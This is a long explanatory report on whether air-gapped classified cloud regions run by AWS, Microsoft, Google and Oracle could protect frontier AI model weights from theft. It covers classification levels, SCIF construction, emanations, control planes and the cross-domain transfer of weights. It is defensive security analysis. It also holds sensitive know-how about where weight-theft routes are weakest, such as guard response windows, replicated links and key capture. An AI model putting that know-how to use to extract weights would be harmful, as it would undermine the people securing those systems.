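# Air-gapped Secret and Top Secret cloud regions as a way to isolate frontier AI models

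## What a classified cloud region is, and what a frontier model would need from it

A classified cloud region is a separate copy of a commercial provider's cloud that holds Secret or Top Secret data and connects only to US government networks at the same classification level. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, Google and Oracle run such regions. Military and intelligence agencies rent computing there much as companies rent it in an ordinary cloud, but the region has no link to the internet and its staff hold security clearances.

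Providers designed these regions to protect the government's data. They now also bring in frontier AI models, meaning models that match or exceed the most capable of their time, which suggests the regions could protect the models too. A company that fears a foreign intelligence service will steal its model might keep it in a cloud that the government already trusts with its secrets. Whether that would work depends on which threats the region blocks and who has access to it.

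### Classification levels and their networks

*Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels of classification according to the harm a leak could do. Information is Confidential if its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the expected damage is "serious", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave". The official who classifies something must be able to identify or describe the damage, and if there is significant doubt about the level, the lower one applies. The Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives administers the order.

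Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence material, often about sources and methods, that agencies keep in restricted compartments within the three ordinary classification levels. Even someone with a Top Secret clearance needs specific approval to access a compartment. Officials write TS/SCI for Top Secret material of this kind.

Secret and Top Secret traffic run on different networks. The Secret Internet Protocol Router Network (SIPRNet) carries the Defense Department's Secret information. *Secret IP*, a service description from the Defense Information Systems Agency, calls it the department's largest command-and-control data network. The Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS) carries TS/SCI. It dates from the Gulf War, when the Defense Intelligence Agency needed a way to send secure voice and video to the Pentagon, according to Breaking Defense's *DIA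 'almost done' with JWICS tech refresh goal to enhance network resiliency*.

Both networks are separate from the public internet. JWICS has hundreds of thousands of users, according to MeriTalk, and some prefer it even for less sensitive work. In the Department of Defense's *Intelligence Communications System Gets Tech Refresh*, the Defense Intelligence Agency's deputy director, Suzanne White, described people using JWICS as "the daily system" to avoid switching between it and SIPRNet.

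The levels also explain why agencies want models inside these networks. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (2026) bars agency staff from entering classified information into an AI system that is connected to the internet or to any environment not accredited for such information. An analyst therefore cannot paste a Secret cable into a public chatbot, and needs a model that runs inside a network accredited for Secret information.

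### Regions and how the classified ones began

A cloud region is a group of data centers in one area that together run the provider's services. AWS divides each region into Availability Zones, which are separate sites of one or more data centers, so that an application can survive the loss of a building. AWS's *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025* describes the same layout for its classified regions. Customers can keep synchronized copies of their data in several zones and send further copies to another region. This is good practice for a military planning system, but a frontier model's owner who wants as few copies of it as possible would need to check the replication settings carefully.

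The first classified region grew out of the Commercial Cloud Services (C2S) contract, which the CIA awarded to AWS on February 14, 2013. The agency had found AWS's proposal far superior to IBM's, though AWS's price was higher. IBM protested, the CIA reopened the bidding, and AWS went to court. Judge Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled for AWS.

The contract was worth $600 million. Nextgov's *Daring Deal* (2014) described a cloud about to serve all 17 agencies then in the intelligence community, and Fortune's *Intelligence community loves its new Amazon cloud* (2015) reported that it went live in August 2014. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was the first to move an application to it. Jason Hess, the agency's cloud security manager, argued that consolidation made the infrastructure less complex and so easier to protect.

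AWS opened a Secret region in 2017, announced a second Top Secret region in 2021 and opened a second Secret region in October 2025. By then it had competitors. In November 2020, the CIA had split a successor contract, Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), among AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM. Bloomberg Government's *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal* includes Google's confirmation that it was selected. In December 2022, the Defense Department awarded the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract with a $9 billion ceiling under which AWS, Microsoft, Google and Oracle compete for orders at every classification level. Companies on either contract still had to build a region and win approval to operate it.

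Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* reports that in 2026 AWS began to offer cleared defense contractors a Secret cloud for their own classified workloads, with Northrop Grumman as the first to deploy it. The service holds a provisional authorization at Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's cloud category for data up to Secret. This is probably the nearest precedent for a company keeping its own valuable assets in a classified cloud, although the assets in this case are still classified work.

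### What an air gap is

Amazon calls its 2014 Top Secret region the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. The official meaning of the term is narrower than the everyday one. NIST's *Glossary*, which the US standards agency compiles, draws on the glossary that the government uses for its national security systems. In that document the Committee on National Security Systems (2015) defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that meets two conditions:

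- the systems have no physical connection;
- any logical connection between them is not automated, so that data crosses only by hand and under human control.

A cable between two networks breaks the first condition, however strict the firewall. A robot that carries disks between two unconnected machines every night breaks the second. A person who checks a disk, signs for it and walks it across the room satisfies both. Data can therefore cross an air gap as long as a person moves it. In practice it must cross, because the software on the far side could not otherwise be updated.

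The wording also fails to mention radio. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022), a message to a mailing list on security rules for web certificate issuers, quotes a proposal to add "or wirelessly" to the first condition.

Strictly, the definition excludes a region that receives updates over an automatic one-way link from an unclassified network, because such a link is physical and automated. Providers use "air-gapped" more loosely, to mean that no path leads to the internet. Such a region is still connected to SIPRNet or JWICS like any ordinary system on those networks, and people log in to it from their desks.

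### Weights, training and serving

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them can run the model. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, explains in its study of weight security why they deserve more protection than a developer's other secrets. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, not counting the data and research. A thief who has the weights avoids all of these costs. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Newer models have long since overtaken the ones these prices describe, but the figures show how much less it can cost to run a stolen model than to develop one.

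Weights are also easier to guard than ideas. An engineer can memorize an architecture, but the weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, and most people who work with a model never need to read them in full. Their size is a better defense against theft over a network, where the transfer takes time and may set off an alarm, than against someone who can copy them to a portable drive.

Training produces a model's weights. Thousands of accelerators, which are specialized chips such as NVIDIA's GPUs or Amazon's Trainium, work on one job for weeks or months, adjusting the weights after each batch of data. RAND cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years. Serving, also called inference, means using the finished weights to answer requests. One copy of a model needs far fewer chips than its training did, and a provider can add copies as demand grows. In fine-tuning, a developer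 or customer trains a finished model a little further on a smaller set of data, which in a classified region could itself be classified. Amazon's announcement of new government data centers lists SageMaker AI for training and customizing models and Bedrock for deploying them.

A classified region would need different things to serve a frontier model than to train one. To serve a model, it needs enough accelerators to hold a few copies and a way to bring in new weights whenever the developer releases a version. Training requires a frontier-size cluster inside the region, along with the training data, the developer's code, and the researchers who monitor the run and fix it when it fails.

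RAND lists five environments in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research on trained models, internal use, a public interface for customers, and on-premises deployment, where a separate organization runs the model independently. Serving from a classified region is closest to on-premises deployment, but it may involve two outside organizations, the cloud provider and the agency.

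### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades the security of model weights by level, according to the kind of attacker a system could withstand. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

- Security Level 1 (SL1) can likely stop amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who spray crude attacks at random targets.
- SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic attempts by professionals who put in moderate effort or have no particular target in mind.
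- SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, which can mount more than a hundred of them a year.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the handful of operations to which the world's most capable states give top priority.

For each level, RAND describes a benchmark set of measures that it considers the likely minimum. It based these on interviews with security and AI experts, who agreed less about the higher levels. For SL4 and SL5, some experts thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Any claim that a facility "meets SL5" is subject to the same disagreement. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, and there is now a draft standard for it.

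Classified computing is named only near the top of this scale. The SL5 benchmark includes protection equivalent to that for TS/SCI, a completely isolated network for stored weights, strong limits on who may supply hardware and software, and eight independent layers of security. A Top Secret region might therefore satisfy the first of these and help with several others, but its accreditation alone would not make it SL5.

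### Whose secrets the region protects

A classified region's customer is typically an agency protecting its own secrets from outsiders. It trusts its cleared users with the data and relies on the provider's cleared administrators to keep the machines running.

A developer that places its weights there is in a different position. Its secret sits on machines that another company may operate, and it answers questions from people whom a government employs. The developer wants those people to use the model without being able to copy it. To the agency, a cleared administrator with deep access to the servers is part of the protection. To the developer, the same administrator is someone who could take the weights. (Google, which can host its own models in its own regions, has less of this problem than Anthropic or OpenAI, though the users are still outsiders to it.)

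Putting a company's model in a classified region may not make its weights classified. Under Executive Order 13526, an official may classify information only if the US government owns it, controls it, or produced it or had it produced. The subject matter of a powerful model might well qualify, since the order covers scientific and technological matters relating to national security. But a model that a company trained on its own account is private property. Lawyers could argue over whether a copy on a government system is under government control, though nothing in the order automatically classifies that copy. The weights can therefore legally remain a trade secret even when an analyst uses them to process Top Secret prompts.

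A developer that also sells the model to the public keeps copies of its weights on internet-connected servers. RAND points out that a less secure copy leaves the weights open to theft, however well the other copies are protected. For such a model, a classified region can at most avoid becoming an easier place to steal the weights. It could do more for a model kept entirely inside the region, but the region would then have to host the training too.

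## How the four providers separate their classified regions physically

Providers separate a classified region in layers, from the fence around the site to the software that manages the servers. They designed each layer to keep outsiders away from government data, and the layers also protect a developer's model weights stored inside. They offer less protection against the people who run or use the region, and some make it harder for the developer to monitor its own model.

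### Site and walls

Providers keep the addresses of these regions secret. The trade publication DCD noted in *Microsoft launches Azure Government Top Secret for US national security contracts* that Microsoft gave no locations, and *Technical Comparison & Benefits*, an overview by the reseller Carahsoft, says only that the regions are in the continental United States. This secrecy is probably a weak defense against a foreign intelligence service, which can look for large guarded buildings with heavy power lines.

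The US Intelligence Community's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), a directive usually called ICD 705, requires every SCIF (a room or building for handling sensitive compartmented information) to meet the same physical and technical standards. One agency can therefore use a facility that another has accredited. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the construction details.

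Under these specifications, an accrediting official approves the design and a construction security plan before work begins. US companies employing US citizens should do the design and construction, though the official can allow exceptions with extra precautions. The site's security manager may check identities, search people at random and inspect vehicles. The planners must also find out who else occupies the building and neighboring buildings.

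The official then considers "security in depth", meaning outer layers that make it more likely that someone detects an intruder before the intruder reaches the SCIF. A military base with its own response force counts, and so does a fenced compound with controlled gates. The specifications suggest different construction for different conditions:

- The standard wall has three layers of gypsum board on metal or wooden studs, with sound insulation and sealed edges. It suffices where staff lock classified material in safes when they are not using it, where the facility operates continuously, or where there is security in depth.
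- A facility that leaves material out of safes and has no security in depth needs a stronger wall, with either steel mesh fixed to the studs every six inches or a layer of half-inch plywood.
- A vault needs at least eight inches of reinforced concrete, or quarter-inch steel plate where the structure does not permit concrete.

A data hall staffed around the clock would probably qualify for the first kind of wall. Providers may well have used concrete, which the specifications also accept, but accreditation alone does not show that they did.

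At a site with security in depth, guards may have up to 15 minutes to respond to an alarm. That is long enough for an intruder to pull several drives from a rack, and a few drives can hold a model of several terabytes. The walls therefore mainly ensure that guards notice a break-in, and a developer has to rely on encryption to make the stolen drives useless.

Exceeding the standard also requires a waiver, even when a specific risk justifies the extra protection. A developer that asked for a stronger building than the agency's own secrets require would therefore need the accrediting official to seek a waiver.

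ICD 705 covers compartmented intelligence, so a region that holds only Secret data need not follow it. DCD noted that Azure Government Top Secret supported the ICD 705 standards, unlike Microsoft's other government clouds. Oracle (2024) describes all of its National Security Regions, including those for Secret work, as built in ICD 705 facilities. The buildings that house classified regions can therefore differ considerably in physical security.

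Inside an accredited SCIF, an agency can set up a compartmented area for people it has briefed on a particular program. In the strictest type, everyone with unescorted access must be briefed on every compartment stored there. A similar room might suit servers holding a developer's model weights particularly well, because only a few of the region's many cleared workers could enter. But agencies create compartments for classified information, and a company's weights may not be classified.

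### Emanations, power and cables

Electronic equipment gives off radio waves and sends faint signals along its wiring, and a nearby listener can sometimes reconstruct data from them. TEMPEST is the government's name for the study of these emissions and the defenses against them.

A certified TEMPEST technical authority reviews each SCIF's plans and determines whether it needs countermeasures. This depends partly on the distance from the equipment to the edge of the "inspectable space", the surrounding area in which a listener could not practically operate or in which the authorities could find and remove one. If signals are weak enough by that edge, the building may need no radio shielding. Otherwise the builders add shielding, such as foil between the layers of the wall.

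A SCIF is not necessarily a shielded room. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, an article from *In Compliance Magazine*, explains that a facility built to ICD 705 often relies on its distance from the perimeter and is not secure against radio leakage by itself. A separate specification, NSA 94-106, calls for shielding on all six sides of a room, with special doors and filters on the lines that pass through. Such a room can weaken signals by 100 decibels at frequencies up to 10 gigahertz, letting out one part in ten billion of the power.

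Whether any provider shields its classified data halls to this standard is not public. It would be a large job, because every power feed and cooling pipe is an opening in the shield, and a hall full of accelerators needs far more of both than a conference room does. AWS's plan for 1.3 gigawatts of AI capacity across its government regions, which Washington Technology reported, would make the job even larger.

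Emanations are probably a minor route for stealing weights, because the signals are faint and noisy while the weights take up terabytes. An encryption key is a better target because it may be only 256 bits long, and a thief who captured one could decrypt a copy of the weights obtained some other way.

Providers publish little about how they supply power to these sites, but they are more open about cables. Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Azure Government Top Secret* (2021) reported that Microsoft's government clouds have their own data centers and network fiber, separate from commercial Azure. Agencies can connect through private high-capacity lines, which AWS sells as Direct Connect and Microsoft as ExpressRoute. Inside a facility, unencrypted classified traffic may run through a protected distribution system, a cable route hardened against tapping.

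### Separate machines and a separate control plane

A classified region has its own servers, switches and drives, but they come from the commercial supply chain. Oracle (2026) gives the most detail about this supply chain, for Oracle Cloud Isolated Region, a version that customers run themselves. The company designs and tests its own hardware and records who has had custody of it from the factory to the data center. The system wipes and reinstalls a server's firmware each time it assigns the server to a new use, so that malicious code from one customer does not reach the next.

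That measure matters because customers share the region. The air gap separates them from the internet but not from each other. Virtualization software, network cards and access rules keep each agency's workloads separate, as in a commercial cloud. A developer's model weights could therefore sit in the same data hall as many agencies' systems, with ordinary cloud defenses between them.

A cloud also needs a control plane, the software that customers and staff use to manage everything else. It includes an identity service that checks who is signing in, a key service that stores encryption keys, a domain name system (DNS) that translates names into network addresses, and a billing system that meters use. In a commercial cloud, many regions can share these services, but a classified region needs its own because it has no connection to the shared ones.

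An AWS partition is a group of regions with its own accounts and credentials. A password or access key from the commercial partition does not work in a classified one, so an attacker who takes over a developer's commercial account gains no control over the developer's classified account. This may be the most useful layer for protecting model weights, since stolen credentials are a common way into cloud systems.

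The separation extends to the staff's tools. Oracle's National Security Regions have no connection to the company's internal networks, so an intruder in Oracle's corporate email would have no path from there to a classified server. Cleared engineers run the regions from dedicated operations centers and handle support tickets on systems inside the classified networks.

Azure Government, Microsoft's cloud for unclassified government work, is less isolated than a classified region. Microsoft describes it as physically isolated from public Azure and separately administered. But it is still on the internet, so an attacker anywhere can at least try its sign-in page, which isn't possible with a classified region.

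The separate control planes run largely the same software as the commercial ones. Oracle calls its classified regions identical to its full commercial regions. Microsoft's *Azure Government Top Secret now generally available for US national security missions* says customers can "build low and deploy high", meaning they can write an application in an unclassified cloud and then move it to a classified one. A flaw in the commercial software will therefore usually exist in the classified copy too, and may stay there longer if updates arrive late, although the air gap makes it harder to reach.

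A separate control plane also makes it harder for a developer to monitor access to its model weights. Its security team works on the internet side and cannot watch in real time who is reading the weight files, because the logs stay in the region. If the regional key service holds the keys to the weights, the developer must also rely on that service's administrators, whom it may not know, to keep the weights secure.

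### One gap around many sites

The air gap around a classified region encloses an entire network rather than a single machine. Oracle connects its National Security Regions only to isolated networks that the government specifies, such as SIPRNet and JWICS. Users log in to those networks from bases, embassies and offices in many places. All of these sites are inside the gap, so an attacker who gets into any of them has crossed it.

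AWS spreads its Top Secret cloud over multiple regions, each far from the others. Microsoft's *Announcing Azure Government Secret private preview and expansion of DoD IL5* described two Secret regions more than 500 miles apart, so that one could take over if a disaster struck the other.

Operators cannot guard 500 miles of cable as closely as the wall of a SCIF, so separation between sites depends on encryption rather than distance or physical barriers. An eavesdropper who taps the fiber gets only scrambled data. The devices at each end usually use public-key algorithms to prove their identity and agree on a secret key, then use that key to encrypt the data with a faster symmetric cipher. An attacker who can break the public-key algorithms can recover the key and read everything that follows. Operators can avoid relying on these algorithms by loading secret keys into both devices in advance.

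On December 2, 2026, the NSA urged owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which include all classified systems, to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* defines post-quantum cryptography as a family of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency told organizations to inventory their public-key algorithms, deal with equipment they cannot patch, and update the protocol that protects their network connections. New purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027. An executive order had already moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030.

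The NSA warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, The Record). These discoveries, not a quantum computer, were the immediate cause. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms. He referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

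Earlier that week, Anthropic had published separate research that also weakens the mathematics behind the replacements at the center of the government's new suite, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The research does not break them in practice, but Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in them over the long run. The NSA therefore stressed that systems should be able to change algorithms again. This is harder for a classified region than for a website, because some of its encryption equipment may be impossible to upgrade and every software change has to cross the boundary.

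The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). They can store these until they are able to decrypt them. This threatens intelligence, which may stay sensitive for decades, more than model weights, which lose much of their value as newer models overtake them. A thief who had to wait until 2032 to decrypt a 2026 model would gain little. A weakness that attackers can exploit now is a greater threat to the weights, because a full copy may cross these links whenever a customer replicates its storage to a second region.

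A developer can reduce this risk fairly easily. It can ask the customer to turn off replication for the weights, and it can encrypt the files itself before they enter any link, using a symmetric key sent by another route. The thief would then have to break both layers of encryption.

### Provider-run regions and customer-run clouds

Most of the features above belong to full regions that a provider builds and operates for many agencies, as AWS, Microsoft and Oracle each do. Google's air-gapped cloud instead runs on machines that the customer keeps on its own premises, and Oracle now sells a cloud of this kind as well.

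Google first checks that the customer's site has enough space, power, cooling and connectivity. A hardware partner then ships complete racks. Someone downloads the software on an internet-connected computer, carries it to the site on a portable drive, and compares its checksum, a short code computed from the file, to make sure it hasn't been altered. After that, the installation needs no connection to Google Cloud. Its management networks stay on the premises, and it can run across several data centers.

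An Oracle Cloud Isolated Region can start at about 12 square meters and takes about 12 months to build. Oracle trains the operators, who work for the customer or a partner, and expects about 50 of them at first. It offers the product to defense and intelligence organizations in any country, with options that include GPU clusters and models from leading AI developers. Customers control the logs, and no data leaves the region automatically.

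Some of these services have more published detail than others. The AWS region counts in the table come from Nextgov's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers*, and the other entries come from the providers and Carahsoft.

| Service | Location | Operator | Networks reached | Levels | Number of regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Secret | US; addresses not public | AWS | Customers' classified networks; names not given | Up to Secret | 2 |
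| AWS Top Secret | US; addresses not public | AWS, with cleared US citizens | Customers' classified networks; names not given | Top Secret | 2 |
| Azure Government Secret | US, over 500 miles apart; addresses not public | Microsoft, with cleared US citizens | Government classified networks; names not given | Secret | 2 at launch |
| Azure Government Top Secret | Continental US; addresses not public | Microsoft, with cleared US citizens | Government classified networks; names not given | Top Secret | More than one; number not public |
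| Oracle National Security Regions | ICD 705 facilities; addresses not public | Oracle, with cleared US citizens | SIPRNet, JWICS and similar | Secret, Top Secret, SCI and special access programs | Not public |
| Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped | Customer's premises | Customer | Customer's choice; no link to Google Cloud needed | Depends on each installation's authorization | Not public |
| Oracle Cloud Isolated Region | Customer's chosen data centers | Customer or partner | Customer's classified networks | Depends on the customer's government | 2 to start; total not public |

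Who operates a region strongly affects who could copy a model's weights. In a provider-run region, an agency's analysts can use a model while AWS or Microsoft staff control the servers. An official who wanted a copy of the weights would need the provider's help or a way around its controls. In a customer-run cloud, the customer controls the building, the machines, the staff and the logs. The developer has to rely on its contract and whatever encryption the hardware enforces to protect the weights from people who can open the racks.

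The customer-run form involves fewer organizations, and so fewer insiders. A developer that trusted the agency completely might prefer it for that reason. A developer that wanted the agency to use the model but not possess it would probably do better with a provider between them.

Both types have portable versions. Google makes an appliance version of its air-gapped cloud that teams can take into the field. Microsoft's *The broadest range of cloud innovation across US government data classifications* describes a transportable data center that can work with or without a network connection. It can run several separate enclaves, so Secret and less classified workloads can share a single unit. An adversary could capture such a unit or steal it in transit, so it is a poor place to store a frontier model's weights unless the weights are useless without a key held elsewhere.

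Customer-run AI is also spreading outside classified work. AWS and Anthropic are bringing frontier models to customers' own premises (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*). This suggests that at least one leading developer will now let its model weights run in buildings that its customers control.

### Contractors and GPU clouds move in

The newest arrangements give more companies access to the air-gapped regions. AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, launched in June 2026 for cleared contractors, uses the existing Secret-East region rather than a new building. According to Amazon, a contractor joins by getting approval from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees classified work at private companies, and then connecting its existing secure facility to the region by a private line. The contractor can set up a new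 classified environment in days, whereas buying hardware and preparing a facility typically took months.

This could let an AI developer become a tenant, with its own account and cleared staff, instead of handing the weights to an agency. To use the service, the developer would need to belong to the National Industrial Security Program, under which companies hold classified information. It would also need a classified workload, and a commercial model's weights might not count as one. Each additional contractor brings another private facility and another group of users inside the air gap.

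In June 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration announced its own cloud environment with AWS for Secret information about nuclear weapons, which US law protects under a separate category called Restricted Data. NNSA (2026) calls it the first cloud with enterprise-wide authorization for such data.

CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to leading AI developers, also wants to bring its platform into classified facilities. On July 30, 2026, it announced a collaboration with Leidos, a large defense contractor. CoreWeave plans to offer both training and inference in SCIF-accredited data centers, with the networking and storage it uses for advanced AI work (CoreWeave, 2026). Leidos would lead the secure architecture, support accreditation and fit the system to agencies' needs. In *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, Constantin (2026) argues that the constraint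 is clearance rather than chips.

If it goes ahead, the project could suit frontier developers better than a general-purpose government cloud, because some already run their models on CoreWeave's platform and would have less to adapt. It would also add two companies whose staff might have access to the weights. The companies have not announced a site, size or opening date, and they say that what they deploy will depend on agencies' missions and federal funding.

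## How data, software and model weights cross the boundary

A classified region needs a steady supply of patches, commercial software, reference data and now model weights from outside. When AWS opened its software marketplace in the Secret Region, the catalog held 170 products from 30 vendors. Each product had to cross the boundary, and every later version must cross it too.

Network operators call the less classified of two networks the low side and the more classified one the high side. A cross-domain solution is an approved device or service that moves data between them and inspects it. Its main components are data diodes, which let data flow only one way, and guards, which allow two-way flow and check each item against a rule set. Where neither is available, people carry the data across on disks.

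### Data diodes

The usual diode design, described in an AWS whitepaper (2024), is a single strand of optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. To bring data into a classified network, engineers put the transmitter on the low side and the receiver on the high side. The transmitter turns the data into pulses of light, and the receiver turns the pulses back into data. Nothing can travel back along the fiber, whatever software an attacker installs at either end, because the high side has no light source on it and the low side has no sensor.

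The missing return path breaks most ordinary network traffic. A normal file download uses the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), in which the receiver acknowledges data and the sender resends anything unacknowledged. Acknowledgments can't travel back through a diode, so a low-side computer ends the TCP connection itself and forwards the data with a simpler protocol that needs no reply. A high-side computer then reassembles the file. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) describes this as a protocol break. The break also protects the high side from attacks that rely on malformed network traffic, because the original traffic stops at the low-side computer.

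The sending computer gets no confirmation that the file arrived intact. Operators can compensate by sending error-correcting data or transmitting the file twice, and the receiving computer can compare checksums. If a large weights file still arrives damaged, someone on the high side has to use another route to request a new copy.

Any inspection of the data has to happen on the computers on either side of a data diode, because the diode itself carries a virus as readily as a patch.

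### Guards and their filters

A common type of guard is a single server with a hardened operating system and a separate network card for each network it connects. It inspects all traffic and applies rules written for that installation. Boeing's *HardwareWall cross-domain data protection* describes one such product, which links unclassified, Secret and Top Secret networks and has had hundreds of deployments over more than 20 years. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends physically separate upward and downward paths, often built from two diodes pointing in opposite directions, each with its own filters.

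Guards resemble firewalls, but *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a US Defense Department briefing (Adam, 2024), explains that a firewall closes doors that are normally open, while a cross-domain solution opens doors that are normally closed.

The filters check a file's type against an approved list and scan for known malware. They may also open the file in a sealed test environment to see how it behaves. For complex documents, a filter can take the file apart, discard whatever does not fit the format's specification, and build a clean copy. It may also convert the file to another format, which keeps the text but destroys code hidden in the original.

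This last defense works poorly for model weights. A filter can check that a weights file contains a valid header followed by the right quantity of numbers, but changing those numbers could change the model. Some older weight formats can also run code when a program loads them, so it is safer to accept only formats that hold plain numbers.

A guard blocks any file it does not recognize. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB, requires systems at Confidential and above to block content that fails validation. The Australian guidance adds that a failed transfer should give the sender no security-related feedback, since an error message could help an attacker. A developer sending weights in a new format might therefore learn only that the file didn't arrive.

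Encryption causes a harder problem because a developer has good reason to encrypt its weights before they enter anyone else's network, but under the Australian guidance, a cross-domain solution should decrypt and inspect encrypted data. If the developer hands over the key, the filtering system holds a readable copy of the weights, which its administrators could also take. Otherwise the government has to accept the encrypted file without anyone inspecting its contents.

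### Carrying disks by hand

With removable media, someone copies the data to a disk on the low side, carries it across and loads it on the high side. How the data is inspected depends on the procedure staff follow. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Data transfers* (2026) requires staff to scan imports for malicious and active content and to quarantine anything that fails until someone reviews it. Staff must also log every transfer and, for Secret and Top Secret systems, verify the full logs at least monthly.

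Carrying data across on removable media best fits the official definition of an air gap, but it is not necessarily the safest method. Adam lists fewer data spills and malware infections from removable media among the reasons to adopt a cross-domain solution. A hurried employee can plug in a disk without scanning it, but data can't pass through a well-designed cross-domain guard without being filtered.

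In May 2025, an OpenAI representative hand-delivered the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory, arriving with armed security and the weights in locked metal briefcases. This account comes from *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), a Vox article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. The weights were for the laboratory's Venado supercomputer, which seems to have joined a secure network only that August. By the end of that month, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that o3 was running on Venado for national security research. Venado is a laboratory machine rather than a cloud region, but the delivery shows that a developer can have its own staff accompany the weights for the whole journey.

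### The Raise the Bar requirements

The NSA's cross-domain office sets the security requirements for cross-domain solutions under its Raise the Bar strategy. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, the strategy covers all those that protect US classified information, as well as those sold for export. The office updates the requirements every year to address new threats and flaws. It keeps the full documents on government networks, so the public knows them mainly through briefings and vendors' descriptions.

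A central requirement is that traffic to or from a "high threat" network pass through hardware that enforces one-way flow, according to Owl Cyber Defense's *Secure Data Sharing Over High Threat Networks*. These networks include the internet and less classified networks connected to a secure one. Owl benefits from the rule because it sells such hardware (data diodes), but the Australian guidance also calls for one-way controls. A modern guard that allows traffic both ways may therefore contain two one-way paths.

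A new product must also pass a security assessment in a laboratory certified by the NSA's office. The office then adds it to a baseline list of the only products the Defense Department may deploy. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *X-ARBITOR* describes months of laboratory assessment before one Air Force system joined the list. Further testing follows at the site where an agency installs the product, and the agency must renew its accreditation every year.

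Adam estimates that building a new cross-domain solution takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. Modifying an existing one requires more laboratory testing. AWS notes that even changing the rule set can be cumbersome once officials have approved a system. An AI developer therefore has a strong incentive to use an existing transfer service and supply its weights in a format the service already accepts.

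### Cloud services that replace the disk

AWS Diode is a cross-domain solution that AWS runs as a cloud service. A customer places files in Amazon S3, the company's storage service, and uses a programming interface to send them from one security domain to another. Customers cannot install their own hardware in an AWS data center, so an agency that prefers its own cross-domain guard has to route the data through its own site.

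The service exists to support the US government. Commercial companies may use it only to supply the government with data or services, which seems to cover a developer delivering a model. AWS's whitepaper explains the customer's side of the service but not the hardware that enforces one-way flow. AWS now labels the online version of the paper, including *What is a Cross-Domain Solution?*, "for historical reference only", so details may have changed.

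In June 2025, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Defense Department's network infrastructure, announced approval to use an AWS cross-domain solution within Citadel, its software development environment. The solution moves data between the unclassified side, at Impact Level 5, and the classified side, at Impact Level 6. Mohseni (2025) writes that such transfers had often meant burning CDs by hand, in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*. A CD holds about 700 megabytes, so a one-terabyte model would fill more than 1,400 of them.

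Oracle sends platform updates to its customer-run Isolated Region through a cross-domain solution or "out-of-band", meaning by a separate channel such as a carried disk. The customer's operations staff then deploy them with largely automated tools. Oracle describes the patching as infrequent, which means fewer crossings to inspect, but known flaws may stay unpatched for longer.

### One model release, from storage to endpoint

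Providers have published little about how they import model weights, so the sequence below combines their descriptions of transfer services with ordinary practice for releasing software.

1. The developer saves the finished weights in a plain format and computes a secure checksum, or hash, for each file. It signs the list of hashes with a private key.
2. It uploads the files and the signature to a low-side staging area, such as an S3 bucket that feeds AWS Diode.
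3. The transfer service confirms that the sender has permission, checks the file types and scans for malware. Files that fail go no further.
4. The approved files cross to storage on the high side. If the weights came on a disk instead, staff can scan it at a secure facility and copy the files from there. AWS (2025) offers DataSync in its Secret Region for copying files from a customer's own storage, with encryption and an integrity check.
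5. Cleared staff recompute the hashes and verify the signature. They should have received the developer's public key earlier by a separate route, because an attacker who could replace both the weights and the key would pass the check.
6. Staff install compatible serving software and load the weights onto the accelerators. That software needs its own verification. In AWS's commercial Bedrock service, the inference system called Mantle accepts only signed and verified updates, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, a repost of an AWS article.
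7. Testers send the model prompts with known results, to check that it behaves as it did outside. When the agency is satisfied, staff open the endpoint, the network address to which applications send their requests.

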